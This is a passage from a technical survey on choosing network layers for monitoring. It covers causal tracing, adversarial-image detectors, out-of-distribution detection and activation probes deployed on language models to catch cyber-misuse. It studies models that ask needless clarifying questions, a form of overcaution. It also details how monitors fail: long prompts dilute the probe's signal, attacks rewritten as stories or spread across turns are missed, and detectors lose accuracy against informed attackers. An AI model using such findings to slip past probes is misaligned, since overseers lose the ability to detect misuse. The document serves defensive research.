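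They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing was most informative for a task they call fact forcing, in which the edit has to make the model give the true answer even though noise has been added to the subject's name, as in tracing. Even there, the tracing effect explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation than the layer did. The result was the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

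Hase and colleagues reply that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact as the model runs, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. Tracing can therefore locate a fact correctly without helping to choose where to edit.

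Later studies qualify this finding but don't overturn it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words over several steps. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. These correlations compare whole curves across layers, which can match even if tracing can't identify the best layer for a particular fact. The layer that tracing identifies for a single fact may also change with the wording of the prompt. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris appeared at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

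Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can't tell which localization method is right by comparing the methods with each other. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store a piece of information before training the model on it.

### When training the causal layers works

In at least one model, confining training to the causal layers was clearly the better choice. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied models that ask needless questions. For example, when a user says to ship the draft addressed to Sam, the model may ask which draft the user means even though there is only one such draft. They trained a probe to predict whether a model was about to ask, then shifted the activation along the direction the probe had learned. In five model families, doing this at the best layer turned 72% to 100%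 of the needless questions into actions. That layer was 55% to 81% of the way through the network.

Zavattari and colleagues then trained adapters either on the layers around that point or on all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted adapter met every criterion they had set in advance in all three repetitions, while the adapter on all layers made the model stop asking some necessary questions. In three other families, the restricted adapter failed and the one on all layers usually worked. In Phi-4, the restricted adapter's result varied between repetitions. They wrote down two rules for predicting which case a new model would fall into, and both failed when they tested them.

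### Whether monitoring is a different question too

Hase and colleagues' reply about editing also applies to monitoring. A monitor only needs an activation that differs between the cases it should flag and those it should ignore, and that activation may have no influence on the answer.

For example, in their experiments on needless questions, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to detect whether a request was really ambiguous. In four of the five families, the probe classified the request as clear from the models' activations even when the models went on to ask about it. Shifting activations along this probe's direction had almost no effect in the two families tested. Making the request look clearer removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma.

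Although this information had almost no effect on the decision, it was useful in a monitor. The researchers corrected Qwen's activation only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. In three tests with 200 requests each, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, while the number of necessary questions fell by only 2 to 4 out of about 93. The tests used short, artificial requests of the same kind as the training data, so the probes might do worse on real ones.

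In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering emotions layer by layer in three models that accept text, sound and images. They read emotions from the activations with probes and steered the models by adding an emotion's direction to the activations at one layer.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
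|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, adding the direction for joy at layer 27 had no more effect than adding a random direction. An operator could still place a monitor at layer 20, the best layer for steering, and lose little accuracy, because Qwen's probe had already reached 95% of its highest accuracy there. Wang and colleagues report that steering was 26 times as strong away from the best probe layer, but this compares an intervention at four layers with one at a single layer. Between single layers, the difference was about sevenfold, and the effect at the better layer was barely distinguishable from zero in that test.

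The separation also exists within a layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that a probe for true and false statements used most were often not those that most affected the model's output. Removing features that only the probe used mainly changed the probe's reading.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the monitor is for. An operator can detect changed inputs using information that the model ignores, but predicting wrong answers requires a signal that varies with the outcome. The ambiguity probe alone would have been nearly useless for predicting wrong answers in four of the five families, because it gave similar readings whether the model asked or acted. Garg and Beck tested both tasks on the same language models. Their probes recognized corrupted prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, but predicting which of those prompts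 would lead to a wrong answer was much harder.

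## Detecting adversarial images without a clean copy to compare

Divergence, gain and patching all require a clean run. A deployed image classifier receives only one version of each image, so a detector needs a substitute for the clean run.

### Substitutes for the clean run

The most common substitute for a clean copy is a collection of other images. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) attached small classifiers to intermediate layers and trained them on clean and attacked images. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (2025), Mumcu and Yilmaz point out that this detector works on attacks like those it was trained on but fails on others.

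*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) uses the distances from an activation to its nearest neighbors to estimate how many dimensions the activations around it occupy. This estimate tends to differ for attacked images. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the method ineffective when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a different network. The detector also needs training examples of the attack. In tests on ImageNet by Yun and colleagues, its AUROC against the iterative attack PGD was 0.98 when the training data included PGD examples and 0.53 when they did not.

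Other detectors learn only what clean activations look like. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trains a network at each layer to compress and rebuild clean activations, so that a poor reconstruction marks an unusual image. The deepest layers separated attacked images from clean ones best. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) reports the opposite for a network split between two machines that exchange activations over a noisy connection. The deeper the split, the more the attacked activations resembled harmless noisy ones. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but the results show that deeper layers are not always better for detection.

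A run on an altered copy of the same image can also replace the clean run. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes covering parts of the image and flagging it as adversarial if its classification is unstable.

The last option is to compare the layers of a single run with each other. Lemarchant and colleagues tried this with CKA and found almost no signal. Yun and colleagues instead predict some layers from others, and they base this approach on where adversarial perturbations grow.

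### The paired test behind "A Few Large Shifts"

The "few large shifts" in the title of their 2025 paper, which they revised in 2026, are the steps at which an adversarial perturbation grows unusually fast. Yun and colleagues expect most of the growth to happen at a small number of consecutive layers. To test this, they do use clean copies. For stage k of the network, let d(k) be the squared size of the difference between the two runs, divided by the number of entries in the activation. The amplification ratio from that stage to the next is

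A(k) = d(k + 1) / (d(k) + 0.0001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero. Apart from the correction for width, this is the square of the gain, so a large ratio also gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of that step.

Harmless changes also grow at some steps, so each step needs its own bound. Yun and colleagues computed the ratios for images that they had cropped, flipped horizontally or altered with random noise. The benign reference bound for a step is the mean of these ratios plus three standard deviations. For example, if the ratios average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 3.5.

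They ran the test on two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG, an older design without residual connections, each on three datasets. The four attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, which is a standard set of attacks. Averaged over the 12 model–dataset combinations, at least one ratio exceeded its bound in 87.5% of attacked pairs and 3.6% of benign ones.

The benign rate is low partly because the bounds were set using the same three kinds of change. In a related test, Yun and colleagues combined the largest ratio with a second score and set an alarm threshold using only noisy images, aiming for 5% false alarms. That threshold flagged 66% of crops and 54% of flips.

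Only 0.1% of PGD images stayed within every benign bound, but 20% of AutoAttack images and 24% of Carlini–Wagner images did.

On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios. This figure makes the amplification seem more concentrated than it is, because the ratios are squared gains. In a network with eight steps, seven ratios of 1 and one of about 16 would give 70%, and a ratio of 16 corresponds to a gain of 4 between layers of equal width.

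The location of the largest ratio varied:

| Dataset | Networks | Most frequent location of the largest ratio | Attacked pairs above a bound | Share of summed ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Last activation to output scores | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Last activation to output scores | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% |
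| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Fourth to fifth stage | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Input to first stage | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% |

In VGG, the perturbation's effect grew most at the very end of the network on CIFAR-10 and at the very beginning on ImageNet. An operator therefore could not reuse the location found on one dataset for another, even with the same architecture.

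Part of this variation may come from the measure. CIFAR-10 has 10 output scores and ImageNet has 1,000, so if an attack changes the scores by the same total amount, the last ratio is 100 times smaller on ImageNet. Arbitrary differences in scale between layers also distort the ratios, as they do Lipschitz constants. Comparing each ratio with its own benign bound largely removes both effects, but they can still distort the share of the sum and the location of the largest ratio. The 87.5% is therefore better evidence for unusual growth than the 70% is for its concentration.

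### Reconstructing earlier layers from the last one

The detector cannot compute these ratios in use because it has no clean copy of the image. Yun and colleagues instead train small networks on benign images to reconstruct the activations of many earlier layers from the last activation before the output scores. For a new image, the detector records the squared reconstruction error e(k) for each of these layers.

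If there are n such layers, the reconstruction score is

(log n − entropy of the errors) × log(average error).

The entropy comes from turning the errors into weights with a softmax. It equals log n when all the errors are the same and approaches zero when one is far larger than the rest. The score therefore rises when errors are large and concentrated in few layers, provided that the average error is above 1. Four layers show how this works:

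| Errors | Average error | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2, 2, 2, 10 | 4 | 1.91 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row has by far the largest errors, but its score is zero because they are equal.

An attack can raise the reconstruction errors without changing the early layers much. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that in ResNet-152 models on CIFAR-10, the early and middle activations of attacked images remained largely faithful to the original class. If an attack makes the network represent a cat as a dog only near the end, the early activations reconstructed from the last activation resemble a dog's, while the actual early activations still resemble a cat's.

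Yun and colleagues add a second score, the stability score, because an attack may leave the reconstruction errors looking normal. To compute it, the detector applies learned transformations to the input and runs the classifier on each transformed image. The score is high when a transformation changes the prediction a lot but the intermediate activations only a little, especially if the original prediction was uncertain. Using one transformation worked about as well as using four.

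To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each one among the scores of clean images and converts the rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. For example, a score higher than 97.7% of clean scores becomes 2. The detector then squares the two values and adds them. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too.

### Detection results and cost

Yun and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. They compared it with several others, including BEYOND, which uses a separately trained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. Square, an attack absent from the paired test, needs only the model's output scores. The table gives AUROCs:

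| Dataset and attack | Reconstruction score | Stability score | Combined | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.993 |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
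| ImageNet, PGD | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.955 |

The combined score is usually as good as the better of its two parts, but on ImageNet under the Carlini–Wagner attack it was worse than either part alone.

Results were more mixed on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The combined score's AUROC against PGD was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100, but it was nearly perfect against Carlini–Wagner on both datasets.

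For the ResNet-110, the detector adds 1.49 times as many parameters as the classifier has, while BEYOND, its strongest rival, adds 11.91 times as many. Even reconstruction networks with only 4% of the classifier's parameters reached an AUROC of 0.996 on CIFAR-100 under PGD, compared with 0.998 for the largest ones tested.

With the threshold set for 5% false positives on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of PGD images, 90% of Carlini–Wagner images, 89% of AutoAttack images and 85% of fast gradient sign images. The AutoAttack result conflicts with the AUROC of 1.000 in the table, because the detector caught only 94% of AutoAttack images even at a 50% false positive rate, which limits the AUROC to about 0.96. The two results must come from different test conditions, and the lower one is safer to use for planning.

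A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for most services. If one in 1,000 images is an attack and the detector catches 90% of them, it raises about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches. Lowering the rate to 1% would cut the false alarms by four fifths, but in a test with the fast gradient sign method it reduced the share of attacks caught from 87% to 58%.

### Whether the detector depends on the jump

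In the experiments, adversarial perturbations usually grow more at some step than harmless changes do, and a detector that reconstructs earlier layers recognizes many attacks. There is only weak evidence that the detector works by detecting this larger growth.

The detector uses many layers at once rather than using the measured jump to choose one. In the researchers' tests, the starting layer made little difference. When both scores started at the same layer, anywhere from 1 to 30, the average AUROC stayed within about 0.01 of the result from choosing the best starting layer for each score separately.

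On CIFAR-10, the largest jump was most often between the last activation and the output scores. The reconstruction score does not cover that step, because it starts from the last activation and works backward. Either a smaller jump earlier in the network or a mismatch that builds up gradually could still raise the errors. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes such a gradual change, in which the features of attacked images move from the correct class to the wrong one across the layers.

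Ablations by Yun and colleagues also suggest that detection depends mostly on the size of the reconstruction errors, and only a little on whether they are concentrated in a few layers or spread across all of them. Using only the size of the errors, without the entropy term, lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.964 to 0.954. Using only the entropy term lowered it to 0.864.

The two measurements also rank the attacks differently. In the paired test, PGD exceeded a benign bound more often than AutoAttack did, but on CIFAR-10 the reconstruction score was better at detecting AutoAttack. This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differed and PGD was weaker in the detection test.

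### When the choice of layers does matter

Mumcu and Yilmaz use selected earlier activations to predict the activation just before the output, and treat a large prediction error as a sign of attack. They reason that an attack changes the early activations only slightly, so the prediction stays close to the late activation the clean image would produce, while the actual late activation moves away from it.

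Across seven attacks, six classifiers and two datasets, the average AUROC was 0.98. The detector was also fast, taking 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop computer with a graphics card. But a preliminary test on DeiT, a vision transformer, showed that the result depended heavily on the layers used for the prediction:

| Attention layers used | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.74 |
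| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 8, 13 and 17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The detector was barely better than guessing on PIF, an attack designed to transfer between networks, when it used the last layer, even though the perturbation should be large there.

Mumcu and Yilmaz explain this as a trade-off. The first layer is too far from the target to predict it accurately. The last layer makes prediction easy, but the attack has already changed it, so the prediction follows the attacked activation and the error stays small. On this account, a detector needs one activation from before the perturbation grows and one from after, because the layer where the perturbation is largest can't show the contrast alone.

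Localizing the amplification could in principle help find such a pair of layers, but Mumcu and Yilmaz chose the layers by trial. They checked on a ResNet-50 that an attack changed the late activation more than the first one, relative to each activation's size, but they did not use the growth between the two to select layers. Choosing layers by trial also weakens the claim that the detector needs no attacked images. The detector trains only on clean images, but the researchers picked layers 5 to 7 for DeiT on CIFAR-100 because those layers detected two attacks best, and the main evaluation includes the same attacks.

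### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it as well as fool the classifier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that detecting adversarial images is much easier than classifying them correctly.

Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance ε. It accepts and correctly classifies a clean image, and for any image within ε of it, it either gives the right class or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn this into a classifier that needs no reject option and is robust up to ε/2:

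1. Run the detector on the possibly attacked image. If it accepts, use its answer.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that answer.

The search always succeeds because the clean image is within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, so if the detector accepts it, the answer for that image must be right.

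The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector that handles 90% of attacks of size 8/255 implies a classifier that handles 90% of attacks of size 4/255, but the best classifiers of the time handled about 79% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

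Yun and colleagues evaluated their detector by robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right or the detector flags, counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell to between 21% and 23% when the attacker knew the detector. Replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one raised it to about 93%, but some of that comes from the classifier's own robustness. The AUROC of Mumcu and Yilmaz's detector fell to about 0.80 against an informed attacker. The near-perfect results on standard attacks therefore apply to attackers who do not know what the operator is monitoring.

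### False alarms on harmless changes

Even without an attacker, the detector can fail when ordinary images change. Yun and colleagues set its threshold on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and measured 5.6% on another 5,000. They then altered the images in five harmless ways and set a new threshold for each:

| Change to the images | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
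|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Switching to a lower-resolution camera could make the detector flag most harmless images. An operator who saw only the alarms would have trouble telling whether the new camera or an attack had caused them.

Recalibration restored the false positive rate to between 4.5% and 5.4%. The way the threshold is set nearly guarantees this, and it does not show that the detector still catches attacks on those images. For pixelated images the threshold must rise a lot, and some attacks that the old threshold caught may fall below the new one.

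Recalibration also requires a sample of new images that the operator knows to be harmless. The false positive rate typically varied by 2 percentage points between samples of 100 images, and by 0.6 points between samples of 1,000. Most services can easily collect 1,000 images, but any undetected attacks in the sample can raise the threshold and make similar attacks harder to detect.

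## Choosing layers to monitor for distribution shift

A monitor for distribution shift should flag inputs of a kind the model never learned. It should also flag changes that an attack detector should ignore, such as a switch to a new camera. Researchers have found that the layers that reveal these changes vary with the type of shift, the model and how the detector reduces an activation to a score.

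### Scoring one layer at a time

Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. To evaluate a layer, they usually record its activations for ordinary inputs and summarize them, for example by their average and spread. They then score each new activation by how unusual it is, for example by its distance from the nearest ordinary activations. They compute the AUROC of these scores for separating held-out ordinary inputs from shifted ones, and repeat the procedure at every layer. Unlike the gain, this AUROC can be computed without a clean copy of each shifted input.

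In most of these experiments, the shifted inputs either belong to new classes, such as pictures of trucks given to a network trained only on animals, or belong to the same classes but look different, for example because of fog or blur.

A layer can be more useful for detecting a lasting shift than its AUROC on single inputs suggests, because an operator can average the scores of many inputs. If ordinary and shifted scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.6 means that the two distributions' means are 0.36 standard deviations apart. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so a shift that affects all 100 inputs moves that average by 3.6 standard errors. An operator can therefore use such a layer to detect that a camera has changed, even though its scores are nearly useless for deciding which single image to reject.

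### The best hidden layer, chosen with hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored every layer of several image classifiers with the same formula, which needs no fitting. If a layer's activation has the entries a₁ to a_N, its energy in the simplest version is

energy = −log( e^a₁ + … + e^a_N ).

At the output layer, the entries are the class scores, and a confident prediction has low energy. For example, scores of 9, 2 and 1 give an energy of −9.0, while scores of 3, 2 and 1 give −3.4. Energy has no such interpretation in a hidden layer. The exponential gives by far the most weight to the largest entries, so a shift that changes only the smaller entries barely affects the energy.

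Guglielmo and Masana then let an oracle pick the hidden layer with the highest AUROC for each shift. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Shifted images | AUROC, output scores | AUROC, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.864 | 0.882 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.943 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.918 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.565 | 0.830 |
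| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.713 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed contrast | 0.924 | 0.999 |

Monitoring the best hidden layer worked better than monitoring the output on all 19 corruptions tested. No single layer was best for every shift. Early layers, which respond to edges and simple textures, did well on corruptions, while the best layers for new classes tended to be later.

The oracle uses information an operator lacks, namely which shift will occur and whether high or low scores indicate it. In some of the best layers, shifted images had lower energy than ordinary ones, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. A layer with an AUROC of 0.1 therefore counts as 0.9, but an operator who used that layer and set the alarm for high energy would do far worse than guessing. Raising the alarm for both unusually high and unusually low scores avoids this problem,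 but each side then needs a stricter threshold to keep the number of false alarms the same.

Even with these advantages, the hidden layers did not always detect new classes better than the output did. Guglielmo and Masana compared them in three architectures and on four training sets, using new classes that were either similar to the training classes or very different. The best hidden layer had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons with very different classes, but in only 6 of the 12 with similar ones.

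They also tried two ways to do without the oracle. The first measured how far the energies of all layers were from those of ordinary images. Its average AUROC was 0.851 for similar classes and 0.890 for very different ones, lower than the 0.876 and 0.912 achieved with the output alone. The second trained the network so that its hidden layers assign low energy to ordinary images and high energy to images from another dataset. This raised the AUROC for very different classes from 0.849 to 0.985, but reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.3% to 78.2%. Some corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, also became harder to detect than with the ordinary network's output.

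### Why another study favors the final layer

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found instead that most of the pretrained vision models they tested detected shift best at the final layer. Switching to a single earlier layer brought small and inconsistent improvements at best. They tested seven kinds of models, with ImageNet photographs as the ordinary inputs and images of plants and animals, scenes or textures as the shifted ones.

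The scoring method probably explains part of the disagreement. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each layer's activation through the model's final classifier or projection and used the probability of the top class as the score. As with the logit lens, a poor score at an early layer may only mean that the final classifier or projection can't decode an activation that does contain information about the shift. Their comparison of layers also left out corruptions, the shifts for which Guglielmo and Masana found early layers most useful.

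Averaging the scores of several layers helped more than replacing the final layer. Combinations of three to six well-chosen layers improved detection most, and in some large models adding more layers made it worse. Versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, benefited consistently, while ordinary supervised transformers hardly changed. CLIP's layers also differed more from one another, and averaging works best when the layers' errors differ. If two layers each have an AUROC of 0.76 and their errors are independent, averaging their scores can raise the AUROC to 0.84.

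### Choosing layers from ordinary inputs alone

An operator rarely has examples of the next shift, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the combination of layers using only ordinary images. They consider combinations that include the final layer. For each one, they average the layers' scores for every image, sort these averages into the bins of a histogram, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p_b log p_b,

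where p_b is the share of images in bin b. They then use the combination with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose scores for ordinary images are most concentrated.

In one CLIP model, this raised the average AUROC over four shifts from 0.899 to 0.934. In another, the average rose from 0.908 to 0.935, but the AUROC on one of the two scene datasets fell from 0.926 to 0.897.

Low entropy does not guarantee good detection. A layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and an AUROC of 0.5. Including the final layer in every combination rules out this extreme case, but the entropy still contains no information about how shifted images would score.

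In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) found that the number of histogram bins used to estimate entropy could change the AUROC by up to 0.193 on brain scans, where they had fewer than 1,000 ordinary samples. They therefore average the entropy over five histograms with 4 to 64 bins.

Rai and colleagues tested both methods on two models that match medical images with text. In UniMedCLIP, the best single layers were early for tissue slides and in the middle of the network for brain MRI, and the final layer was best for neither. The near shifts for tissue slides were other cancer types, species and imaging conditions, and the far shifts were images of cell samples. For MRI, the near shift was CT scans, and the far shifts came from two other collections of scans. The table gives AUROCs:

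| Model | Shift | Final layer | Layers chosen with one histogram | Layers chosen with five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | Tissue, near | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| UniMedCLIP | Tissue, far | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| UniMedCLIP | MRI, near | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UniMedCLIP | MRI, far | 0.086 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| BioMedCLIP | Tissue, near | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| BioMedCLIP | Tissue, far | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
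| BioMedCLIP | MRI, near | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
| BioMedCLIP | MRI, far | 0.490 | 0.607 | 1.000 |

Layers chosen with five histograms had an AUROC of at least 0.97 in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the near shifts in tissue slides, no method did much better than guessing. These shifts include the kind of change that a new hospital scanner would cause.

UniMedCLIP's final layer, with its AUROC of 0.086, is an example of the problem with direction. It separated the unfamiliar scans from the ordinary ones quite well, but the unfamiliar scans mostly had the higher confidence scores, so an alarm for low confidence would have missed nearly all of them.

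### Retraining the right layers is a different problem

An older line of research seems to offer a simple rule for placing monitors. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained one part of an image classifier at a time on a small labeled sample of shifted data and kept the rest fixed. The best part to retrain depended on the shift:

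| Shift | Example | Best part to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| The images look different | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | First block |
| The classes contain new subgroups | Different kinds of vegetables | A middle block |
| The relation between images and labels changes | CIFAR-10 with each label y replaced by 9 − y | Last layer |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, retraining only the first block gave accuracy almost 3 percentage points higher than retraining the whole network. On tissue slides from different hospitals, retraining only the first layer of a vision transformer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while retraining the last three blocks raised it to just 87.5%. But on satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three blocks raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, compared with 36.0% for the first layer.

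The layers that need retraining are not always the ones to monitor. For corruptions, they roughly coincide with the early layers that Guglielmo and Masana found useful for monitoring. In the experiment with replaced labels, however, the images are ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the activations have the same distribution as before at every layer. A monitor would have an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere, including at the last layer, which is the best one to retrain. An operator could discover this shift only by comparing the model's answers with new labels.

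Another test shows a milder version of the problem. Hair color was correlated with gender in the training photographs of celebrities but not in the new data. Each new photograph can look ordinary because only the proportions of the groups have changed. A monitor that checks one image at a time would have little to detect, even though the classifier may rely on a correlation that no longer holds.

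### Probes in deployed language models

Companies run probes on language models to detect harmful requests or actions. A distribution shift can make these probes miss harm or raise false alarms.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. All of their probes read one fixed layer in the middle of the model. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of which were harmless code.

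| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest token scores (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

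The linear probe missed almost every long attack, but a different probe on the same activations caught 97% of them, so the choice of layer did not cause the misses. The probes differed in how they combined the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 500 tokens contributes less than 0.1% of an average over all tokens. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance. The probe in the last row caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts.

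Training on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The window-based probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, was less reliable under other shifts. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Reflection AI compared three layers when building a monitor for its language model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the monitor, which scores every token for signs of a harmful request or harmful assistance, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained six types of classifier on the activations entering blocks 23, 26 and 30, and used validation data to choose the layer and settings for each type. They chose block 26 for three types and block 30 for the other three. The best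 layer may therefore depend on the classifier, although small chance differences could also produce this split. They give no reason for considering only those three blocks.

Their final monitor reads block 26. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions and then kept it fixed for data from different sources:

| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
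|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and harmless tasks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a vendor | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake, a vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Real coding sessions (SWE-chat) | | 0.6% |

The false positive rate varied from 0.6% to 19.3%, though the highest figure has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. An operator would need to recalibrate the threshold for each source, as with Yun and colleagues' image detector.

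The training data also had a large effect. Alfano and colleagues trained the same type of probe either on synthetic sessions alone or on a mixture of about the same size that included deployment and vendor data. They measured performance with AUROC restricted to false positive rates up to 10% and scaled so that guessing scores 0.5. On deployment and vendor sessions, the probe scored 0.698 with synthetic training data and 0.836 with the mixture. A low score under distribution shift can therefore come from the training data rather than the choice of layer.

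There is little direct evidence on how a probe's depth affects its performance under distribution shift. Mitra (2026) reported in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that probes in the first few layers often failed on new attack templates, but has since added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Lindsey adds that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make activations readable by training one copy of a language model to describe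 an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this technique in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, not to monitor live requests. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with probes, and later stages include a model-based reviewer and human responders (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

### How to test whether gain predicts detection

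None of these researchers chose layers by gain. Testing whether they should have would require measuring gain and detection AUROC at the same layers, for the same model and shifts, and correlating the two. None of the studies cited here reports both. Guglielmo and Masana give an AUROC for every layer but no gains. Yun and colleagues measured amplification, but their detector combines many layers. Labiosa and colleagues found that typos that break an answer separate from typos that don't in late layers, but this does not show where a typo is easiest to detect.

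The opening example already gave a reason to doubt that the correlation would be strong: a layer makes detection easier only if it stretches the shift more than it stretches ordinary variation. Suppose that a layer's scores for ordinary inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a shift moves their average by m without changing the spread. Then

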